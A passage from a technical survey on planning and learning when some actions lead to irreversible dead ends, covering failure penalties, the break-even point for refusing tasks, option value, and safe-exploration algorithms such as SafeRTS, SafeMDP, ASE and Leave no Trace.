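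The better tie-break depends on what the costs represent. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) describes drones sent to fight a wildfire. If a drone crashes after ten seconds, the operator cares that it crashed, not how long it flew. But if the costs are fuel bills, somebody has to pay for the failed runs too.

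The remaining approach puts a finite price *D* on failure. In Kolobov and colleagues' version, the agent can also pay *D* in any state and give up. The lowest expected cost *J*(*s*) from a state *s* then satisfies

*J*(*s*) = min{*D*, min over actions *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *J*(*s′*)]}

where *C* is the cost of an action, *T* is the probability that it leads to *s′*, and the sum covers all possible next states. Without the option to give up, a state with a slim chance of success could cost more than a dead end.

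The expected costs of the three roads are 12 + 0.1*D*, 10 + 0.1*D* and 4 + 0.2*D*. The truck gives up at once if *D* is below 5, takes the forest track if *D* is between 5 and 60, and takes the coast road if *D* is above 60.

| Objective | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest chance of arriving | Mountain or coast road |
| The same, then lowest cost of successful runs | Mountain road |
| The same, then lowest cost of all runs | Coast road |
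| Penalty of 4 | Give up |
| Penalty of 20 | Forest track |
| Penalty of 100 | Coast road |

Kolobov and colleagues state that any finite penalty above some threshold leads to the same policies as their success-first rule. Their proof sketch covers only the chance of success, and the two rules can still choose differently between policies with the same chance. In the example, no penalty is high enough to make the truck take the mountain road, because the penalty rule includes the 30 units incurred when the truck breaks down there.

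The penalty method is much faster, though. On 21 competition problems, Kolobov and colleagues guessed a penalty of 500 and always got a policy that was optimal by both standards, in at most a tenth of the time the success-first method needed. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty *D*, and a low value can hide large differences in risk. With a penalty of 4, for example, an action that costs 3 and always reaches the goal has the same expected cost as one that costs 1 and fails half the time.

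Roche and colleagues show that a planner that penalises failure can still prefer a route that is riskier and costs more when it succeeds. Their safe route always succeeds and costs 20. The risky one succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails early at a cost of 5. With a failure penalty of 10, the risky route's expected cost is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19. The planner prefers it because early failures keep the expected cost low. Any penalty above about 11.7 would make it choose the safe route.

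They propose that a human operator set a minimum chance of success, and that the planner then minimize the average cost of the successful runs. With a minimum of 80%, the planner would send the truck along the forest track. Operators may find a success rate easier to choose than a penalty, but this objective also has a flaw. Suppose every delivery succeeds, half of them in 2 hours and half in 10, for an average of 6 hours. If the minimum is 50%, the planner can cut the average for successful deliveries to 2 hours by abandoning every delivery that turns out to be slow.

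None of these objectives distinguishes refusing a task from failing at it. A climber who stays at home cannot reach the summit, so a planner that puts success first sends the climber up even if 99 in 100 die on the way. The finite penalty is the same whether the agent gives up at home or reaches a dead end. An agent that would rather refuse than fail needs a separate penalty for each.

### The break-even point

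Let *V* be the value of a completed task and *L* the extra loss at a dead end, such as a wrecked truck. A sound planner, meaning an agent that acts only on sound plans, refuses a share *ε* of its tasks and completes the rest. A replanner attempts everything and hits a dead end with probability *p* per task. If refusing costs nothing beyond the value of the task, the sound planner earns (1 − *ε*)*V* per task on average, and the replanner earns (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*. The sound planner does better when

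*p*(*V* + *L*) > *εV*

If it refuses 20% of tasks and the replanner hits a dead end in 2%, *L* must be more than 9 times *V*. In general, *L* must be more than (*ε*/*p* − 1) times *V*. The table gives this factor for other values of *ε* and *p*.

| Share of tasks refused | Dead end in 0.1% of tasks | In 2% | In 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 1.5 | Sound planner always better |
| 20% | 199 | 9 | 1 |
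| 50% | 499 | 24 | 4 |

These figures depend heavily on *p*, which an agent may not know. After 100 tasks without a dead end, *p* could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, a sound planner that refuses 20% of tasks is worth using if *L* is more than about 5.7 times *V*. But if *p* is zero, the refusals aren't justified, however large *L* is.

Refusing also loses less if somebody else can do the task. If a person takes over each refused task at a cost *H*, the sound planner does better when *p*(*V* + *L*) > *εH*. With *ε* still at 20%, *p* at 2%, and *H* equal to a tenth of *V*, this holds for any *L* above zero.

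An agent can follow a sound plan wherever it has one and decide separately about each of the other tasks. This helps because replanners such as FF-Replan sometimes hit dead ends in problems that have a safe solution. Suppose half of the 2% comes from such problems. Following sound plans removes that half without refusing any tasks. The other half falls on the 20% of tasks that have no sound plan, where it amounts to a 5% risk per task. Attempting those tasks is then worthwhile unless *L* is more than 19 times *V*.

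### When a dead end stops all later work

So far, an agent that fails at one task goes on to the next. If the dead end destroys the agent's only truck, it also loses all its future tasks. With *n* tasks to do, the sound planner completes (1 − *ε*)*n* on average. The replanner completes the *k*th task only if it has avoided a dead end *k* times in a row, so its average is

(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … + (1 − *p*)^*n* = (1 − *p*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)/*p*

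The table uses the same 20% and 2%, and leaves out any loss other than the unfinished work.

| Number of tasks | Completed by the replanner | Completed by the sound planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 8 |
| 22 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 42.5 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 49.0 | 800 |

The replanner completes more tasks in short runs but falls behind at about 22 tasks. However long the run, it completes at most 49 on average, because by then it has probably lost its truck.

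A mixed strategy does slightly better than either. Suppose all the risk falls on the 20% of tasks without a sound plan, so each of them carries a 10% risk. On average, an attempt then gains 0.9*V* and loses a tenth of the value of the agent's future work. It is worthwhile only if that future work is worth less than 9*V*, which is true when at most 10 tasks remain afterwards. With 100 tasks, the agent should therefore refuse every risky task among the first 89 and attempt them all among the last 11. It completes about 81 tasks on average.

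So an agent with a long working life has reason to be cautious even when no single task matters much. But if the owner can replace the truck by the next day, *L* is only the price of a truck and a day's work.

### The value of waiting

Often an agent can put a task off and decide when it knows more. Economists have studied this choice for decisions about land. A developer can build on a wild valley now or later, but nobody can restore the valley afterwards, and its future value is uncertain. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year identified a benefit of preservation that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out: while the valley is intact, people can still use what they learn about its value to decide whether to build. This is a reason to wait even for a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes.

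Jinhua Zhao, an economist at Iowa State University, gives the example of an investment that costs $84 and pays either $15 or $5 a year forever, with equal probability. The investor finds out which after a year. At an interest rate of 10%, the investment is worth either $150 or $50. The table gives today's value of the two choices in Zhao's example and of two variations on them.

| Choice | If it pays $15 | If it pays $5 | Average |
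|---|---|---|---|
| Invest now | $66 | −$34 | $16 |
| Wait a year, learn, then decide | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| Wait a year and invest without learning | $60 | −$30.90 | $14.50 |
| Invest now, with the right to a refund after a year | $66 | −$3.10 | $31.50 |

Investing now makes a profit on average, but waiting is worth nearly twice as much because the investor can avoid the bad case. This advantage depends on both learning and irreversibility. Waiting would only delay the profit if it brought no new information, and an investor who could get a refund should go ahead at once.

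*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates these effects. The simple option value is what the chance to invest later would be worth without learning, here $14.50. The quasi-option value is the value of what the investor will learn by waiting, here $30 − $14.50 = $15.50. Investing now is right only if its expected profit exceeds the sum of the two, but here the expected profit is $16 and the sum is $30.

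The same reasoning can justify refusing a task for now if useful information will arrive in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, note that the balance between acting and waiting may change if the decision itself generates the information. If the records never show a truck leaving C, keeping a truck at C reveals nothing about that drive. Waiting helps only if someone else will demonstrate or describe the drive.

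### Why learning does not always favour caution

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that expecting to learn more doesn't always mean people should be more careful about irreversible harm. *Information and the concept of option value* also finds that some of the earlier conclusions need to change when the choice is how much to develop, rather than whether to develop at all.

Fisher and Hanemann explain one reason with the example of a polluted lake, where doing nothing causes the irreversible harm. Suppose a treatment plant costs 6 units this year or 7 next year. One more year of pollution does no lasting harm, but there is a 50% chance that a second year would wipe out fish worth 20. If nobody expects to learn anything, building now is best, since it costs 6, compared with 7 for building next year and an average of 10 for never building. But suppose a survey will show by next year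 whether the fish are in danger. The town can then wait and build only if they are, at an average cost of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, which makes another year of pollution better than building now.

This happens because either option can cause a permanent loss. The town can't get back the money it spends on the plant, but it can wait a year and still save the fish. If the first year of pollution could kill them, the survey would come too late, and building now would be best with or without it.

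Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if failing to act in it means that acting later would never be worthwhile. They prove that in a critical period the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for acting. When the harm sets in later, or is only temporary, the prospect of learning can strengthen or weaken that case, although they expect that it will usually strengthen it.

Whether a period is critical depends on values as well as on what is physically possible. Fisher and Hanemann mention a steel mill beside a lake that someone could later convert into a bowling alley. Building the mill is physically reversible, but that matters only if someone expects the conversion to be worth its cost eventually. Similarly, an agent's action is irreversible in practice if undoing it would take too many resources.

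### When refusing is irreversible too

The world changes while an agent waits, so refusing a task isn't always the safe choice. In Fisher and Hanemann's account of polluted lakes, another species may take the trout's place, and the trout then don't return even when the water is almost as clean as before.

Deadlines have the same effect, and a planning model can represent them. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, study problems with a limited budget. Each state includes the amount left, every action reduces it by the amount that action uses, and the agent fails if it falls below zero. If the budget is time, waiting also uses it up. Lost time can't be recovered, so waiting is irreversible, and waiting too long leads to a dead end. A rule against irreversible actions is no help to the agent here, because every option, including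 waiting, breaks it.

The break-even calculation can include this. If each refusal causes an extra loss *R*, the sound planner does better when

*p*(*V* + *L*) > *ε*(*V* + *R*)

With refusals at 20% and dead ends at 2%, *L* must exceed 9*V* + 10*R* for refusing to be the better policy. If a truck carries medicine, and a patient who doesn't get it suffers a loss of 5*V*, so *R* is 5*V*, then *L* must exceed 59*V*. If refusing is as bad as failing, so that *R* equals *L*, the values cancel out and only *p* and *ε* matter. The agent should then maximize its chance of success, as the climber's planner did, and attempt even a task that will probably fail.

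A refusal need not be final before the deadline. If the truck has to leave by noon and the agent has no sound plan at ten o'clock, it loses nothing by waiting, and it can use the two hours to ask someone about the road or look for another record. At noon it can no longer wait, and it has to compare the risk of going with the harm of not going, based on what it knows by then.

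## Acting and exploring while keeping a way back

An agent can avoid dead ends without a sound plan for its whole task if it proves before each step that it will still have a route to safety afterwards. Under this rule, a truck with no guaranteed route to the customer could leave the depot, as long as there is always a known route from its next position to somewhere it can park. This requires less proof than a sound plan, because the route only has to reach a safe place, but more than replanning, which assumes without checking that the agent can recover.

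If the agent has a good action model, the main difficulty is finding these routes in time. If it has no model, it also has to explore and judge whether it could return from places it has never visited.

### A route to safety at every step

A moving car can't wait for its planner to finish, so real-time search gives the planner a fixed time for each decision. While the agent carries out one action, the planner searches outward from the state where that action will end. When time runs out, the planner sends the agent towards the most promising state at the edge of the search. LSS-LRTA\*, a standard real-time search method, eventually reaches the goal if there are finitely many states and the goal is reachable from all of them. In other problems, the agent may head towards a dead end that lies just beyond the edge of the search.

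*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) requires the user to supply a test that recognizes safe states. It calls a state comfortable if it is safe or if the planner has found a route from it to a safe state. In the paper's racetrack problem, a car can change its speed by 1 in each step and is safe when it stands still. At a speed of 5, it covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 squares before it stops, so its state is comfortable if the planner has found 10 free squares to brake in.

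Their planner, SafeRTS, alternates between searching for the goal and searching for safety. It first examines ten states in search of the goal, then takes the most promising state at the edge of that search and looks for a route from there to a safe state. An estimate of the distance to safety guides this second search. For the car, the estimate is its speed. If the planner finds no route within ten states, it doubles the limit for the next round, and after a success it resets the limit to ten. When time runs out, the agent moves only to comfortable states. If the planner has not found one, the agent waits in place if it can, and the search continues.

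Cserna and colleagues prove that a version of SafeRTS keeps the agent out of dead ends and eventually reaches the goal. The main conditions are that the model is exact, the start and the goal are safe, the goal is reachable from every safe state, and the agent can wait in any safe state. A parked car meets the waiting condition, but an aircraft in flight doesn't. The user also has to supply a test for safe states, and if few states pass it, the agent will hardly move. No real-time planner can be safe in every problem, because a safe road and one that leads to a dead end may look identical as far as the planner can search.

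The researchers tested SafeRTS on three racetracks and on 100 traffic problems, in which the agent crosses a 50 × 50 grid full of moving obstacles and is safe only in scattered bunkers. LSS-LRTA\* often crashed, even when it could examine 1,000 states for each action. On the racetracks, its estimate of the remaining distance made crashes more likely because it favoured high speeds. A simpler repair, using any safe states that the ordinary search happened to find, helped but was unreliable. SafeRTS never failed, even in traffic, where the start was not always safe and the proof did not apply. It also crossed the traffic almost as quickly as an agent following an optimal route.

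SafeRTS wastes some effort by proving that states are safe before it has finished searching for the goal. Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019), in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, show that leaving these proofs until that search is done never takes more work and may take less. They tested this on Airspace, a problem in which the agent moves faster the higher it flies, but all except the lowest levels contain obstacles. At altitude 5, 89% of states have a route down to safety, averaging 6 steps. At altitude 15, only 35% do, averaging 25 steps.

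In Airspace, the agent flew faster with the new planner than with SafeRTS. It flew faster still when the planner spent 90% of its time on safety proofs instead of 50%, because the agent can use the high altitudes only if the planner can complete the long proofs they require. But SafeRTS often finished sooner on one racetrack, and neither planner was clearly better in traffic.

### Why explorers usually assume they can get back

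An agent without a model has to find out what its actions do. Many learning algorithms, such as R-max, add a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. The proofs that such an agent soon learns to act well assume ergodicity, which Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe informally as the assumption that any mistake can be forgiven eventually. They object that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored them properly. People learn more carefully. A novice flying a model helicopter keeps it low enough to land safely if switched off, and a skier avoids a slope that leads into a valley with no lift.

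Moldovan and Abbeel turn the assumption into a requirement. Their agent has a home state *s*₀ and a belief β, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. It follows an exploring policy π*ₒ* until a recall at a random time *T*, and then switches to a return policy π*ᵣ*. The exploring policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

average over β of Pr(the agent gets back to *s*₀ | π*ₒ* until *T*, then π*ᵣ*) ≥ δ

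If δ is 0.9, the helicopter has at least a 90% chance of landing safely when its owner calls it back.

Simpler definitions are wrong. A list of permitted actions is not enough, because an action with a small risk may be acceptable once but not a thousand times. It is also not enough for a way back to exist in every world the agent considers possible. The climber on the ledge with two drainpipes always has a way down, but can't tell which pipe it is.

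Averaging the possible worlds into one model also fails. Suppose a door is equally likely to be always open or permanently locked. In the average model, it opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through, but the real chance is 50% however many times it tries.

The exact problem is hard to solve because one return policy has to work in all the possible worlds. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a huge range of other problems for which nobody has found one. Suppose the way home has many junctions, and the policy must fix in advance whether to turn left or right at each. The agent has several maps, any of which may be correct. On each map the route passes three of the junctions, and the agent gets home if it turns the right way at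 any of them. Finding a set of turns that works on every map is the same as solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem.

They therefore calculate a lower bound on the chance of return by using the average model and subtracting a penalty for each step whose outcome is uncertain. In their terrain problems, the penalty is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a step that has probability *p* of being possible.

Suppose the only way back is over a ledge that has an 80% chance of being low enough to climb. In the average model, each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, so the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average to get home. Each attempt carries a penalty of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the expected total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 1 − 0.4, or 60%, compared with a real chance of 80%. The agent may therefore refuse a step that meets the requirement, but if its belief is right, it never accepts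 one that does not.

With this bound, standard methods can find the best return policy and then the best exploring policy that satisfies the requirement. The agent repeats the calculation after every step. On a grid of 50 × 100 squares, this took about 5 to 11 seconds per step, compared with less than 2 seconds for exploration without a safety requirement.

### Safer exploration that covers more ground

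In Moldovan and Abbeel's first experiment, every square of a grid has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. An explorer based on R-max dropped into places it could not leave. With the return requirement, the agent explored a larger share of randomly generated grids because it stayed free to move.

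The second experiment simulated a rover on a real height map of Mars that covered 2 km by 1 km in 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of no more than 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain over 15,000 steps, measured by the reduction in the entropy of its height map.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
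|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without a requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. It did just as badly with a 98% requirement calculated from the average model without penalties. Even the strictest version of the proper requirement more than doubled what the rover learned, though it learned nearly five times as much under the loosest version as under the strictest.

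The percentages apply to each decision, so the operator of a rover can't read the 98% as the chance that the rover survives the whole mission. After every step, the agent treats its current position as the new home and applies the requirement again. If it took the full 2% risk 100 times, the chance that it could get back every time would be 0.98^100, or about 13%. The actual risk should be much lower, because the bound is conservative and many steps carry no risk.

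The requirement also depends on what the rover believes about the terrain. If it underestimates how often slopes are too steep, it overestimates its chance of getting back. It must also be able to learn about a slope before driving down it, for example with a camera, because once it reaches the bottom it may be unable to climb back up.

### Enlarging a safe area from the inside

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume more about the world and obtain a guarantee for the whole run. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, is given the outcome of every move but not the safety value of each state, which must never fall below a threshold *h*. The agent starts in a small area known to be safe.

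The safety value also has to change gradually, by at most *L* for each unit of distance. The agent can then learn about a place without going there. For example, with a threshold of 2 and an *L* of 1 per metre, a value of at least 5 at one point means that every point within 3 metres is safe.

The agent may visit a new state only if the state is safe, reachable and returnable. In symbols, the area it may use in round *t* is

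*Ŝₜ* = *Sₜ* ∩ *R*^reach(*Ŝₜ*₋₁) ∩ *R*^ret(*Sₜ*, *Ŝₜ*₋₁)

Here *Sₜ* contains the states whose safety value is almost certainly high enough. *R*^reach contains the states that the agent can reach in at most one step from the previous area, and *R*^ret contains those from which it can return to that area through states in *Sₜ*. The algorithm finds the returnable states by working backwards. It starts with the previous area, adds the safe states from which the agent can reach it in one step, and repeats this with the enlarged set. A crater floor may be flat and easy to reach, but it never enters this set if the crater's walls are too steep to climb.

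Within the permitted area, the agent looks for places where a measurement might enlarge the area, then takes the shortest safe path to the one it knows least about. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the agent never enters an unsafe state. It also maps everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, with a finite number of measurements.

Researchers tested SafeMDP on a 120 × 70 metre area of Mars with a hill and a crater. A rover that avoided steep climbs but didn't check for a way back quickly got stuck. One that checked for a way back but had no limit on steepness tried to cross the edge of the crater. SafeMDP avoided both problems and explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area. But the researchers had to tune its settings to this terrain and used narrower safety margins than their proof requires, so the proof does not cover the result.

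SafeMDP also slows down as data accumulates, because the time for each update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep SafeMDP's tests for reaching a state and returning from it, but estimate safety from a weighted average of nearby measurements, so each update takes constant time. On a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, their method's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, a successor to SafeMDP. The new method never broke the safety limit, and SNO-MDP broke it once.

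Murali and colleagues also report that their method found nearly three times as many safe states. That ratio is doubtful, because their table lists 1,979 safe states on a grid with only 1,600 states. They acknowledge that the method needs more measurements, which could matter more than computing time for a rover that has to drive to each measurement point.

Both methods still need to know where every move leads. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* removes this requirement for continuous motion. Its method considers every model of its motion that fits the data. Its set of safe states can grow as it learns, and its exploration time has an upper limit.

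### Practising somewhere safe

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) presents Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm that learns from similar situations to explore safely when the effects of actions are both unknown and random. For example, a tightrope walker who has to cross between two skyscrapers can practise on a similar rope close to the ground, whereas measurements of nearby places would not help.

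The user gives the agent a list of analogies. Each pairs an action in one state with an action in another, matches their possible results, and limits how much their probabilities can differ. A given movement shifts the walker's position the same way on both ropes, so trials on the low rope give evidence about the high one.

The agent also needs to know a minimum probability τ for every outcome that can occur. Without it, the agent could never rule out an outcome it had not seen, which is the difficulty SAM+ has with random effects. If τ is 5%, a possible outcome has at most a 1% chance of not appearing in 90 trials. The agent can therefore list the possible outcomes before it takes a risky action and be almost certain that the list is complete.

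ASE first plans a route to the goal, assuming the best about every uncertain action. If the whole route has already been shown to be safe, the agent follows it. If some actions on the route haven't been shown to be safe, the agent practises similar ones inside its safe area. Unlike R-max, it doesn't have to test everything.

An action counts as safe only if the agent can afterwards return to its original safe area with certainty, without doing anything dangerous on the way. This excludes "safe islands", areas where the agent would come to no harm but which it could never leave. With high probability, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. It also does noticeably worse than the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps.

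Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on a grid with islands of safe squares and on a simple platform game. Neither ASE nor versions of other algorithms restricted to actions proven safe ever reached an unsafe state. Three unrestricted algorithms reached unsafe states an average of 85, 915 and 5,016 times on the grid, and 83, 768 and 542 times in the game. ASE also took far fewer poor steps while learning than the other safe algorithms.

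The researchers built both worlds, so they could supply correct analogies. Outside a simulation, somebody has to judge which differences between the two settings matter. For example, there may be wind between the skyscrapers and none near the ground. If the analogy leaves out the wind, a thousand successful crossings of the low rope will make the agent confident about a windy crossing it has never practised.

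### Learning to undo

An agent can also learn the way back by trial and error. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies at once. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to restore the starting state, so the agent can practise again without a person putting everything back.

The agent also uses the reset policy to detect actions it may be unable to undo. Before each forward action, it estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for returning to the starting state and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the probability of a successful reset. When the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, the agent does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person has to reset the environment, which the researchers call a hard reset.

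In a small grid world, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulation of a robot arm pushing a puck, the method eventually did as well as ordinary training with half as many hard resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended up running better, because it spent less time waiting at the bottom. Practising the reset also helped where nothing could go permanently wrong. A robot with a ball and cup learned to catch the ball from below only when it had to drop the ball and start again, rather than keep it in the cup.

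Unlike SafeMDP and ASE, this method has no safety guarantee. The agent can't learn to avoid a danger until it has encountered that danger or a similar one, so training includes some falls off the cliff. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Recent tests have shown how much learned resets depend on an environment where it is hard to get stuck. Without outside help, an agent with even a small constant risk of getting permanently stuck will almost certainly do so in a long enough run. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built tasks that let them vary how easily an agent gets stuck without making the goal any harder to reach. In one, a robot arm moves objects around a table. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from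 10% to 95%. With outside resets, the share stayed at zero.

To check that irreversibility was the cause, they added a shelf just below the edge that kept fallen objects within reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but the robot never got stuck. In a navigation task with an inescapable trap, *Leave no Trace* and another reset method ended up stuck in nearly every run at the hardest setting. When the trap was made escapable, they ended up stuck in none. Methods designed for safe learning also got stuck more often as the trap grew. An exception was a method that learns a model of the world and plans with it, which got stuck while exploring but eventually found a way to cross the trap at speed.

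Shaik and Venkataraman also tried a safety shield that steps in before a failure. It accurately predicted whether a state was recoverable, but the predictions helped mainly when the agent still had room to steer away. *CRONOS* (2026) reports a similar limit for robots that learn several tasks in a row. A simple rule that resets the scene whenever an object falls off the table or out of reach worked better than a learned reset, partly because the robot can get stuck while practising the reset itself. Learned resets reduce how often a person has to help, but someone still has to be available.

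### What each method has to know in advance

| Method | Knowledge it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRTS | An exact model and a test for safe states | A route to safety at every step |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Correct probabilities for how the world might be | A minimum chance of return at each decision |
| SafeMDP | Where every move leads, how fast safety can change with distance, and a safe starting area | With high probability, no unsafe state in the whole run |
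| ASE | Immediate dangers, correct analogies, a minimum probability for outcomes, and a safe starting area | With high probability, no dangerous action in the whole run |
| *Leave no Trace* | A measure of how well the start has been restored, and a person to help | Nothing |

The first four methods can fail if this knowledge is wrong, and none of them can check all of it on its own. A rover that assumes that slopes change gently may drive over a sudden drop while its calculations still show that the rover is safe. An agent with good records of earlier work may do better to learn a safe action model from them, which requires no assumptions about distance or similarity. Without records, somebody has to supply the first safe area, or the agent has no safe first step.

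### Coming back to a changed world

All these methods count an agent as having returned when its state description matches the earlier one, so, like reversibility tests, they miss any change the description leaves out. In Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars experiment, the state is just the square the rover occupies. A rover that drives out and comes back therefore counts as having returned, even though its battery is emptier and its wheels are more worn.

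Adding the battery charge to the state creates the opposite problem. If the rover can't recharge, every drive becomes irreversible, as in the Mystery problem, and a rule that requires an exact return forbids them all. The designer has to decide which parts of the state must be restored exactly and which only have to be good enough. "At the base with at least 20% charge" describes a set of states the rover can return to, and SafeRTS accepts safe states of this kind. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version of their requirement, in which the agent must be able to return within a fixed number of steps. This would also help, as long as the battery lasts that long.

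When designers specify what an agent must be able to restore, they may leave out things that matter to other people. Cserna and colleagues suggest that their approach could suit an agent that hosts an exciting party but must always be able to restore the house by dawn. That agent could meet its requirement even if the party kept the neighbours awake all night. Similarly, an agent that reads a private letter can't restore the owner's privacy by putting the letter back in its envelope.

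Poor sensors make this worse. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a real robot has only noisy observations to determine whether it has restored the starting state. They add that if nobody can tell the two states apart, the method has succeeded in leaving no trace. That is true only if someone looks closely enough. A robot that puts a glass back in the right place may have cracked it, and the reset will look perfect if the camera only checks the glass's position.

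### Useful steps that have no way back

A strict return requirement also rules out some of the best actions, such as the truck's one-way drive from the junction to the customer's house. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent could finish at either of two goals, one of which it could never leave. The reset policy kept the agent away from that one, which did no harm because the other was just as good. If the one-way goal had been the only one, it would have kept the agent from finishing. The researchers avoid this case by assuming that a reset is possible from at least one of the best states.

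SafeRTS would allow the truck's delivery, because it requires only a route to some safe state, and the goal counts as safe. But this protects only the current task. The truck can't leave the house once it arrives, so if its next package is for the industrial estate, it is already in a dead end. Requiring a route back to the junction would have kept the second delivery possible but ruled out the first.

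A way back is also worth less when the agent has little work left, which is why the agent with 100 tasks did best by leaving the risky ones until near the end. A fixed minimum chance of return doesn't account for this, so a rover's operator has to lower the minimum late in the mission to let the rover enter a crater it can't leave.

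## What can be learned when some mistakes are permanent

SafeMDP and ASE can explore safely because they start with knowledge of where it is safe to begin and how to judge nearby or similar situations. Without such knowledge, an agent can learn what an action does only by trying it, and after some actions it can no longer use what it learned. Learning theorists have worked out how much an agent can still achieve under these conditions, and how much it helps to be able to ask somebody.

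### Regret and the two doors

Theorists usually measure a learner by its regret, which is the total reward it misses by not following a reference policy, normally the best one for the world it is in. Suppose a truck can take either of two roads each day, one earning 1 unit and the other 0.6. An agent that tries each road once and then keeps to the better one has a total regret of 0.4 units, whether it works for a week or a century, so its average regret per day shrinks towards zero. A problem counts as learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps.

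Suppose the agent has to choose between two doors on the first day. Behind one it will earn 1 unit a day forever, and behind the other it will earn nothing. The doors look the same, and the agent can never come back out of either. If it picks the left door with probability *p*, its expected regret over *T* days is (1 − *p*)*T* if the left door is the good one and *pT* if the right one is. At least one of these is *T*/2 or more, so no learner does well in both cases. More time doesn't help, because the agent finds out which door was good only after it has gone through one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same argument with two actions, one of which leads to a trap.

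If the agent could come back out, it could look behind both doors and lose one day at most. Most guarantees of sublinear regret assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Some rule out traps, and others return the agent to the start after each episode. Another approach is to judge the agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. The agent behind the wrong door then counts as doing perfectly, because nothing it could do there would earn more.

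In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) define recoverability in terms of reward. Their definition compares an agent that follows the best policy from the start with one that does the worst possible things for *t* steps and then switches to the best policy. The world is recoverable if the difference between the reward the two can expect from that point on shrinks to zero as *t* grows. Leike and colleagues prove that in such a world, an agent that eventually does as well as possible from its current position also has sublinear regret, given some conditions on how it discounts future rewards.

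Without recoverability, even an agent that knows everything about its world can have linear regret. Suppose it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 a day, and can have either 1 unit a day for a week and nothing afterwards, or half a unit a day forever. The discounted value is 5.2 for the first option and 5 for the second, so the agent takes the first. After 1,000 days it has earned 7 units instead of 500.

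### Why a thorough explorer meets every trap

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, whatever world it is in, it eventually does as well as possible from where it then is. This is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret, because earlier mistakes don't count. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that in a dangerous world, an agent that meets even this weaker requirement ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, with probability 1. An incapacitated agent is one that can no longer bring about its own destruction, for example because it is stuck somewhere with nothing dangerous in reach.

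The proof starts with an agent that could press a red button at any time but presses it only ten times in its life. A second world is identical until the eleventh press, which brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world it therefore never gets that reward, and so it is not asymptotically optimal there. To be asymptotically optimal in every world, the agent has to press the button infinitely often, and the same is true of any other course of action it keeps having the chance to try. If every press carries the same small risk of destroying the agent, the agent will eventually be destroyed.

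The argument needs three assumptions. First, the agent must be unable to rule out any computable world in advance. Second, the real world must offer no way to get almost the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues note that the conclusion holds even without this second assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents already in the literature. Third, some recognizable situation must occur infinitely often, and a fixed course of action must lead from it to destruction with at least some minimum probability.

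The result depends mostly on the first assumption. Most people who had pressed the button ten times and got nothing would not take seriously the idea that an eleventh press brings paradise. An agent can ignore such worlds too, but then it gives up the guarantee. The theorem also describes what happens in the limit, not how soon it happens. If an agent explores less and less often, its hardware could wear out first.

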